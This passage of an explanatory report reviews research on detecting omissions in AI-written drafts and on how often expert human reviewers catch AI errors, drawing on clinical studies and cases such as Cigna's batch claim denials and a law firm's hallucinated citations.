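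The list of facts accounts for less than a third of the improvement. On a held-out part of the test set, an ordinary scoring judge reached 0.57 on omissions. With the list in its prompt, but still giving one overall score, it reached 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which had a similar list and had to return a verdict on every fact, reached 0.79. An overall score can hide a single omission because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. In one test, clean notes covered an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. The team caught 7.6% of omissions when they flagged notes by that average, and 20.6% when they applied the rule about absent critical facts to the same verdicts, with the same rate of false alarms.

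Both methods missed nearly all the omissions in 57 pairs where the team deleted the main statement of a fact but left a second mention elsewhere. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section while the doctor's conclusions still refer to it. The pipeline caught none of these omissions and the single prompt caught four. The remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, so a colleague who looked only at the examination section would miss it, even if the note as a whole is arguably complete.

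The test results did not carry over to real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes from three commercial products, and 87 of the notes had a verified omission. The pipeline detected 52% of these but also flagged 22% of the notes that an earlier check had cleared. The prompt detected 85% and flagged 44%. Real notes leave out many small things, so a checker finds something missing in a large share of them, and some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier check missed. When the team reset the prompt's threshold using the real notes, the prompt detected 32% with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An organisation that buys such a tool would have to repeat this calibration on its own documents.

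The study also has a commercial interest behind it, since Composo, the company that produced it, builds evaluation tools and designed the recommended pipeline. The physician who validated much of the work and sided with the pipeline in all ten disputed cases is a co-author, but did not know which method had reached which verdict. An independent clinician tested only the scale for grading severity. On the other hand, the team released its prompts and benchmark judgments, and it reported that the judge in its own product scored 0.52 on omissions. The finding that ordinary judges miss omissions seems solid, since it also appeared in AbsenceBench, but someone without a commercial interest in the pipeline needs to confirm exactly how well it performs.

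### When the model has to write the list

Fact-by-fact checking can still miss omissions, because a judge won't look for a fact that isn't on the list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models write such lists. In one test, a model is given a short list of words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either judges one word at a time or writes out all the words that fit. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), their F1 scores rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The models understood the rules, since they could write them as small computer programs almost perfectly, but they had difficulty producing the complete set in one go.

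Most of the errors were omissions, and models were also bad at finding omissions in finished answer keys. They detected wrongly included entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. Chen and colleagues also report that omissions outnumbered other errors by ten to one in the answer keys of a live system with 43,227 scored items, though that count relies on a model's judgment in place of ground truth.

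"Which warnings have to go on the outer carton?" is this kind of listing task. A model might correctly answer whether the driving warning is mandatory when the planner asks about it by name, but still omit it when asked to list every warning. The clinical pipeline's task is easier because all the facts are in one transcript. A labelling answer would have to take its list from the current guideline, and a list drawn from the 2021 version would also lack the driving warning.

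Past human work can help identify what a complete answer should include. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in AI-written summaries of hospital stays, whose records are far too long for every detail to belong in the summary. It uses 5,000 admissions with clinician-written summaries and labels each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records by whether the summary reflected it. A model trained on these labels predicts which sentences a clinician would include. For a new admission, OmitEHR takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, uses a language model to check whether the AI-written summary covers each one, and flags those it doesn't cover as possible omissions. This takes under 20 seconds and costs between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary.

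Two clinicians reviewed up to ten candidate omissions per admission for 25 admissions, without knowing which method had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 candidates from OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 from a method in which a language model judged importance. So the tool finds real omissions, but the review didn't measure its detection rate because nobody counted the omissions it missed. The tool also bases importance on old summaries. If a hospital began to require a new item last month, those summaries would not include it, and the tool would be unlikely to rank it highly.

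Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, take a different approach. They change one fact in the source, for example from "three quarters of primary schools" to "two thirds", and leave the summary alone. Then they measure how probable a language model finds the summary before and after the change:

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | altered source)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary mentions the fact, it should fit the altered source less well, so Δ should be large. Otherwise, Δ should be small.

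On 80 matched pairs, the method separated summaries with and without the fact at an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while the best method that read only the text reached 0.64. But the score also changed when the researchers only reworded the fact. A simpler version of the method, with one replacement per fact, had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.78, which fell to 0.59 to 0.62 after correcting for the effect of rewording. The user must also name the fact in advance, so the method could test a summary for the driving warning but could not discover that the warning belongs there. Two of the three authors work at Intapp, a software company.

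### Would a stronger model solve this?

Many of these figures come from models that have since been surpassed, and some of the failures look fixable with more capable models. In Chen and colleagues' word lists, GPT-5.1 did worse at listing members than at judging them, by 0.26 when it had to answer at once but by only 0.01 when it could reason first. The single prompt for clinical notes went from useless to the best detector in the study when its model was given room to reason. Large models applied an explicit end date almost without error, while small ones struggled. Next year's judges may therefore miss fewer than the current two-thirds of omissions.

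Greater capability has not helped in every case, though. When models had to write tests for computer code from a prose description, reasoning narrowed the gap for one strong model and did nothing for another. In the clinical study, performance stayed at chance on cases that mentioned the fact a second time, even with reasoning. Better knowledge did not protect GPT-5.5 from old documents either. It answered at least 92% of the reversal questions correctly on its own, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones on this test (Ahmed et al.). Future training might make models rely less on old sources, but they would still need a way to tell that the 2010 manufacturing standards were in force and the 2021 labelling guideline was not.

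Training on current information can bring a small model close to the accuracy of larger ones. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on current cancer guidelines. Its accuracy in assigning cancer stages rose from 57.6% to 64.8%. Without such training, GPT-5.4 scored 65.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3%. The researchers, who work for a healthcare AI company, present the comparison with large models as context, not as a controlled test.

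The same study shows that an outdated answer key can make a better model look worse. The key for an older benchmark's lung cancer questions is now largely outdated. After the small model was trained on current guidelines, its score rose from 44.8% to 58.4% on up-to-date lung cancer questions but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% against the old key. GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% against the old key. If the drug company kept using its 200 test questions from before Country B's new guideline, it could likewise reject a better assistant for giving the current answer.

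Other failures occur because the model never received the information it needed. A model reading a consultation transcript cannot detect an allergy that the patient didn't mention. The labelling assistant could not determine which strength of tablet the planner meant, although a better assistant would have asked. Which details are important can also be a local decision. Without guidance, two strong models grading the severity of clinical details agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With written grading rules, a different pair reached 0.66. Fox and colleagues caution that the models and items also changed between the two tests, but the rules probably explain much of the improvement.

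Whether the assistant can tell that Country B's guideline is outdated depends partly on what it can search. If the 2025 version is public and the assistant may search the web, a capable model might find it, because the search supplies the missing information. If the assistant may use only the company's corpus, which holds only the 2021 version with no end date, it can at best warn that it cannot confirm the guideline is current. It would have to attach the same warning to every valid guideline without recorded dates, and the specialist would soon learn to ignore it. Some organisations use a confidence score to decide what an expert should see, but this would not reliably flag the problem either, because a faithful reading of the wrong document can still score highly.

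## How often do expert reviewers catch a model's errors?

In the experiment closest to everyday review of AI drafts, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Reviewers did worse in some other studies and much better in others, depending on how obvious the errors were, what they could compare the draft with, and whether reviewing was their main job. Nearly all of these studies were in medicine, so their figures are only a rough guide to labelling, law or finance.

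### Twenty doctors and eighteen draft replies

In an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*). Four of the drafts contained errors (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). One had a typo in a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

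Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error, according to the medical news service epocrates. On average, a physician missed the errors in 66.6% of the defective drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each defective draft unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in.

Omissions were not clearly harder for the physicians to catch than other errors. The draft about the sick child gave generic advice on stomach viruses and no urgent warning, and 15 of the 20 physicians missed the problem. But 13 missed even the error that physicians caught most often, and a difference of two people in a group this small could easily be chance. Language-model judges, by contrast, did far worse on omissions than on other errors. The physicians also had an advantage over the labelling specialist, because the message in front of them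 described the child's symptoms.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. An organisation that only asks its reviewers whether a drafting tool is reliable could get an equally reassuring answer.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis if they had written the reply themselves. The patients were fictitious, and a doctor who knows the child might read more carefully. In practice, doctors can also ignore a draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots made little use of the drafts and that nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. The share of defective replies that reach real patients may therefore be lower than in the simulation.

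### How wrong advice affects a diagnosis

Researchers can isolate the effect of a wrong output by giving two groups the same cases and planting errors in the advice that one group sees. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of this kind, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half saw unaltered recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

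The group given flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the average gap across all six cases was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the gap on the other three was about twice as large.

However, the comparison group had good answers to consult, so part of the gap reflects help that the other physicians did not receive. A third group working without AI would have shown how much of the gap came from following bad advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals also measured unaided performance. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

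The 2023 mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists shows how much experience helps. Dratsch and colleagues first showed the radiologists ten suggestions that were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
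|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists thought they were testing a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied the suggestions. The figures therefore measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from an algorithm, and can't be used to predict error rates with a real product.

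Automated aids can also hurt skilled readers more than less skilled ones. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite a study of older software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. With the software, sensitivity, the share of real cases a reader detects, rose by 0.016 among the least discriminating readers but fell by 0.145 among the six most discriminating. An organisation that looks only at a tool's average effect could miss the harm to its best reviewers.

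People may defer to human advice in the same way. Roy and colleagues describe an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as AI advice. Wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved an answer may therefore be less useful than one who can't.

### Dictated notes and dedicated reviewers

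*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). The notes in that study went through two reviews and doctors carried out only the second, so the drop can't be attributed to the doctors' review alone.

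Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that doctors at two American health systems had dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software transcribed each note, a professional medical transcriptionist edited the transcript, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. A pharmacy or medical student made a reference transcript of each note by replaying the recording at different speeds. An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

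| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors, all notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then removed about half of the rest. A hospital therefore can't expect to reach 7.8% if its doctors check raw drafts without a transcriptionist. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study of emergency doctors who edited speech recognition text themselves. Their documents had 4.3 times as many errors as typed ones and took 18% longer to produce.

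Dedicated reviewers probably explain much of the improvement, but the transcriptionists also had an easier task than the doctors. The raw drafts contained an average of 38 errors of all kinds, so a transcriptionist had reason to expect errors in every note. Many were plain nonsense, such as "cereal" for "serial". The doctors received much cleaner text, and a professional editor had already missed the clinically significant errors that remained. The doctors signed half of the notes more than 23 hours after the notes were ready, by which time their memory of the dictation may have faded.

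Some doctors apparently did not read the whole note. When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a conspicuous blank for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had a blank, and in three of these the missing word was clinically significant. Other doctors clearly engaged with the text, since they added information to 59 notes before signing.

A language model rarely writes "cereal" for "serial". Its errors are more like another in the study, where "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" became "adequate evaluation", which is fluent but means the opposite of what the doctor said. A transcriptionist with the recording can catch this error, and a reviewer can catch a similar one in a model's draft by checking it against the right source, if the organisation gives them the time.

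*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more recent evidence in favour of review. In this randomised trial, general cardiologists used a medical language model called AMIE and reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. They usually identified the hallucinations, and the combination of model and cardiologist led to fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed. They also described many of the hallucinations as mild, such as an assumption about the patient's sex.

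### What an unedited note reveals

Doctors sometimes sign AI-written notes without editing them. *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* (Bala, 2026) treats this as a sign of declining vigilance and cites a pilot in which doctors left nearly 15% of notes unedited. Bala is an analyst who writes for a medical billing company.

The primary study, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), covers 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note, produced 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing data for only 960 of them. Physicians left 143 of those 960 (14.9%) unedited, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words.

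An unedited note may have been correct. The physicians also assessed 356 drafts for errors and found none in 242 (68%). If that sample is typical, physicians who read every draft carefully and corrected only the errors would have left far more than 14.9% unedited. But physicians may also have left some notes unedited because they did not check them carefully. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the 143 unedited notes contained errors, and finding out would require comparing those notes with the recordings.

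A high editing rate doesn't prove careful review either. Individual physicians changed an average of 1.9% to 69.3% of the words, and those at the upper end may be rewriting sound text to suit their own style. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, several physicians edited each defective draft but left the error in. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring how editing changes over time, which makes more sense than setting a minimum editing rate. If a physician who used to change a fifth of the words now changes almost none, a manager should find out whether the drafts have improved or the physician is reading them less carefully.

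Many edits correct the substance of a draft. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, researchers coded the changes to notes from 200 consultations. Clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). They changed language style much less often (7.2%).

In 248 emergency department notes described in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians also added more than they deleted, with medians of 50 words added and zero deleted. A doctor who was present at the consultation can add missing details from memory.

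At Davis, 19 of the 356 drafts, or 5.3%, contained an error that the physicians rated as a serious risk if left uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not recommended. At that rate, about 53 of every 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error. Reviewers who caught a third of these, as in Biro and colleagues' simulation, would leave about 35 in the record, and reviewers who caught half would leave about 27. This is only an illustration, since the detection rates come from other kinds of document, but it shows why the quality of the review matters even when the error rate in the drafts is low.

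### Why reviewers miss errors

When most drafts are sound, careful checking usually finds nothing, and people gradually check less. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their simulation, even though 22% of the drafts contained errors. Errors were more common in the main part of the mammogram experiment (30% of suggestions) and in the flawed-advice group of the Pakistani trial (half of cases). Serious errors were much rarer in the notes at Davis. If people become less careful as a tool becomes more reliable, the experiments may overstate how well reviewers would catch errors at work.

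Bala argues that a scribe that was wrong half the time would keep doctors alert. The Pakistani result casts some doubt on this, because the physicians lost accuracy even though the advice contained errors in half of their cases. But they saw only six cases, which gave them little chance to learn that the advice was unreliable.

Time pressure is probably another cause, but the evidence is mostly indirect. The unfilled blanks led Zhou and colleagues to ask whether doctors had enough time for even a superficial check. In simulations covered by O'Kane and colleagues, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, which adds up to an hour and a half a day for 20 patients. If appointments already fill that time, clinicians will probably skip some of the checking.

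People also defer more to a machine as its output becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Opening a cited guideline takes a minute, but confirming that no other guideline applies may take an hour.

Correcting a draft can also be tedious. C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 patient message conversations, which suggests that drafts sometimes add editing work. A reviewer who would have to rewrite most of a reply has an incentive to accept one that is nearly right.

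Fluent text may also make people less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *AI CONSILIUM* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a related study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

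The best direct evidence comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial of warning signals. In the trial, 72 physicians trained in AI each assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived each rating from the average assessment of three language models from different families.

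The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be considerable or quite small. Because the physicians received both signals together, the trial doesn't show whether the benchmark figure contributed anything.

The traffic light is also only as reliable as the three models behind it. It could be green for an answer that faithfully reflects Country B's old guideline, just as a confidence score could be high for that answer.

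Explanations have a weaker record of helping reviewers catch errors. Bokov and colleagues describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and visual explanations did not prevent this. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians' answers often stayed the same or got worse after a biased response from the model, though some unchanged answers may have been right. Showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help. The confidence interval for the effect ran from an odds ratio of about 6 to nearly 5,900, so its size is very uncertain.

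Reviewers can also decide for themselves before they see the model's output. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, which Bokov and colleagues summarise, some physicians received the AI's opinion first and others received it as a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources alone. However, better diagnosis overall doesn't prove that physicians who decide first reject more of the model's errors.

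Deciding first would also use up much of the time the draft is meant to save. The labelling specialist would have to list the mandatory warnings herself before opening the assistant's answer, and she would include the third only if she found the 2025 guideline. She could do this for questions where a missing warning would be dangerous and review the rest as usual.

Training alone does not seem to be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had received 20 hours of it. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the effect of the training is unknown.

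Asking reviewers specific questions is a quicker option that deserves a proper trial. Taylor and colleagues gave their physicians a form with separate questions about information that the draft had wrongly included, left out or invented, and about bias. The physicians took a median of 38 seconds to fill it in, not counting reading time. Omissions were the most commonly reported error, in 18% of drafts. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the questions helped physicians find more errors. A version for labelling might include questions about whether the reviewer had confirmed that each cited guideline was in force and had compared the answer with the guideline's full list of warnings.

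### Does the reviewer improve on the model alone?

Reviewers who accept bad suggestions and sometimes reject good ones could make the final result worse than the model's own. Early trials with GPT-4 gave this worry some support. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 physicians work through up to six written cases in an hour, some with access to the model and some without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

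The physicians therefore gained little from having access to a strong model. In a later trial on patient-care decisions, physicians with GPT-4 improved their scores but took longer, and Bokov and colleagues report no automatic advantage over GPT-4 alone. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, both ways of working with AI also improved on conventional resources but did not reliably beat the AI by itself. Meta-analyses from 2026 found that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one on several measures of diagnosis, though the effects vary and the studies have a substantial risk of bias.

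So the evidence that models help doctors with diagnosis is better than the evidence that doctors improve on the models. GPT-4 is also far behind current models. As models improve, reviewers in tests like these have fewer errors to correct but just as many opportunities to change a right answer into a wrong one. An organisation can score drafts before and after review to find out whether its reviewers improve them.

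Such results don't justify removing the reviewer, partly because the tests differ from real work. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks. A written case gives the model and the physician the same information, but at work a doctor can also examine the patient or notice that the patient seems confused. Similarly, the labelling specialist can call the planner and ask which strength of tablet he means.

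Average accuracy also counts every error equally, however serious its consequences. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 answers right and one of its five errors could kill someone. A reviewer corrects the dangerous answer, misses the other four errors and introduces harmless errors into two correct answers. The score falls from 95 to 94, even though the review was worthwhile. The score can also rise after a harmful review, if the reviewer corrects several trivial errors but introduces a dangerous one. Organisations therefore need to record how serious the errors are as well as how many remain.

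Review has purposes besides accuracy. Someone has to answer for the decision, explain it to the person it affects and reverse it if necessary. Australian guidance that Bala quotes leaves clinicians responsible for the accuracy of AI-written notes. Accountability is a good reason to keep a qualified person in charge, but it doesn't protect the patient from errors that person misses. An organisation that keeps reviewers mainly for accountability should say so and use other checks to find errors.

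Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. Bala argues that writing a note forces a doctor to think through the consultation. A doctor who mostly corrects drafts gets less of this practice. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions better than their junior colleagues. If junior staff learn the work mainly by approving drafts, they may never develop the same resistance. The Goh and Pakistan trials lasted little more than an hour for each physician, so they can't show whether this happens. An organisation could find out by having its reviewers complete a few cases each year without the model and comparing their results over time.

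## When does human review become symbolic?

Many physicians in the trials missed errors even though they were free to reject the model's advice. An organisation can make this much worse by giving reviewers no realistic chance of finding errors or no practical way to stop them. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which a person actively questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning behind an output. They find repeated warnings in the literature that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or the text is fluent enough.

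### What a reviewer needs

The labelling specialist's approval means little unless she has evidence independent of the model's account, enough time, relevant expertise, and the authority to reject an answer without penalty.

If the assistant showed the reviewer only its answer and its own summary of the guideline, she could check only whether two texts from the same model agree. In the carton example, she could open the guideline itself, but the assistant's search had selected it, so her evidence was only partly independent of the assistant.

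A reviewer with a minute and a half per answer often has time only to approve it, since she would have to do some research to justify a rejection. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that scarce time, productivity targets and standardised work push officials to accept outputs routinely instead of scrutinising them. In his own research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He gives no figures, but if he is right, a manager who sees output rise in the first few months may not notice that reviewers are becoming less careful.

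A specialist who knows only Country A's rules would see nothing odd in two warnings for Country B. She would probably still check the spelling, the layout and whether each statement had a citation, and her approval would look the same as one from an expert in Country B's rules.

If the planner can order the cartons while the reviewer's objection waits for a manager, her review is only advice. She may also lack the authority to fix the cause of an error. If she can reject an answer but can't have the 2021 guideline withdrawn, the same error will probably come back next week, and a colleague may miss it. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, argues that someone must have the power to suspend a system, and that a reviewer without institutional support may satisfy the rule only on paper.

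The penalty for rejecting an answer can be mild. If a specialist's manager ranks staff by answers cleared per day, every rejection counts against her immediately, while a wrong approval has no consequence for her unless someone traces a misprinted carton back to it. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that oversight depends on whether the institution is willing to bear the cost of an override. That cost reduces the savings the organisation bought the tool to achieve, and they found no law or standard that resolves this conflict.

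It is unclear which of the five conditions matters most. Most of the oversight studies that Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed took place in simulated settings, and researchers have rarely measured how often reviewers override a system in actual work. Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee a good review, because the reviewer still has to carry it out.

### Cigna's batch denials

The American health insurer Cigna is a well-documented case of approval with little or no review, although its system matched billing codes and did not use a language model. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the system from internal documents and interviews with former staff. The system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks the test a doctor billed for against the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts that test. When they don't match, the claim goes to a medical director,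 a doctor Cigna employs, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

Former employees said that Cigna's medical directors signed claim denials in batches without seeing patient records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. At one minute per claim, this would have taken her about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year.

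On this account, the reviewers were qualified doctors, but they lacked the time and the patient files they needed to apply their expertise. Cigna also sent them monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slow reviewers, so it is unknown whether a doctor who insisted on opening files would have been penalized.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and require many more medical directors. Former executives said that an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. Requiring a doctor's review had therefore made small claims too expensive to refuse, until doctors began signing denials in batches.

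Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for one of the patients, Nick van Terheyden, who was a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, the condition the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor cited the patient's records, so access to evidence evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment.

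Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process, applied after treatment, that speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. On its fact page, Cigna said that medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. A spokesperson told Healthcare Finance News that Cigna automatically pays the vast majority of claims that go through PxDx, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. Becker's, in *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, also reports Cigna's statements that most members pay nothing extra after a denial and that its doctors have no incentive to deny claims.

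These figures show how often Cigna denies claims, and a small share of a very large volume can still be 300,000 denials. They don't show what a doctor looked at before signing. Cigna has since asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over PxDx, as InsuranceNewsNet reports in *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. ProPublica gives no figure for wrong denials, and counting successful appeals would not provide one, because Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal.

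### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

On 9 April 2026, the American law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court. Opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026). In a letter to the judge on 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) confirmed that the errors included AI hallucinations. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, wrote that the firm's AI policy had not been followed and that its ordinary citation review had missed the errors.

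Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026) counts roughly 40 corrections across several filings, many to page numbers and wording. Sullivan & Cromwell attributes some errors in the motion at least partly to manual mistakes and does not believe AI caused any of the errors in its other filings.

Sullivan & Cromwell requires lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use AI tools, and it tracks and verifies completion. The training tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything." Dietderich mentions no comparable tracking of citation checks. The firm could apparently show that its lawyers had been trained to verify citations, but not that anyone had verified the ones in this motion.

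The failed condition is harder to identify here than at Cigna. The reviewers presumably had access to the court decisions, which are independent evidence, and the firm has ample legal expertise. The motion was urgent, but Dietderich did not blame a shortage of time. Most likely the firm's lawyers had what they needed and did not use it. The firm has not disclosed who was responsible, so it is unknown whether a reviewer skipped the citations, checked only some of them or never received the final draft. Above the Law suggests that lawyers edit more lightly when AI tools do more of the drafting and people join the work later, but acknowledges that nobody outside the firm knows how automated its process was.

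*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers Who Will Own the Failure*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, reads too much into the case by treating it as conclusive proof that no human review can work. By the firm's own account, its lawyers broke its rules. Opposing counsel found the errors in about a week, though whether they used software is unknown. They had a strong incentive to look because a mistake in the motion helped their side. A reviewer inside the firm has less incentive, because finding the same mistake would delay an urgent filing and embarrass a colleague.

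A smaller case in Delaware shows lack of time more clearly. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had violated professional rules after AI-invented authorities appeared in a brief. One was the local counsel, a lawyer who handles filings in that court for colleagues based elsewhere. He said he had received the brief at the last minute. He could presumably have refused to sign it, but a reviewer who gets a document just before a deadline must either approve it largely unread or miss the deadline.

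### Deloitte Australia's refunded report

In 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report after an outside academic noticed references to works that did not exist. The corrected version disclosed that the team had used a language model. Either Deloitte or the department that commissioned the report could have looked up the references before it was published.

Independent evidence was available here too, because anyone can search a library catalogue for a cited book. Probably nobody looked up each reference, perhaps because each organisation assumed that the other had. Expertise may also have mattered, since a specialist is more likely than a generalist to be suspicious of an unfamiliar title attributed to a well-known colleague. We can't tell from the refund who checked the report at either organisation, how long they had, or whether the model invented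 every false reference.

### Who takes the blame?

When an approved answer turns out to be wrong, the record shows the reviewer's name. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. She argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, and this protects the system. If the drug company had to recall its cartons in Country B, it would find it easier to blame the specialist who approved the answer than whoever left the 2021 guideline in the corpus or the manager who set the length of her queue. Elish developed the idea from historical accidents, including some in aviation and nuclear power, so her work doesn't show how often this happens in document review.

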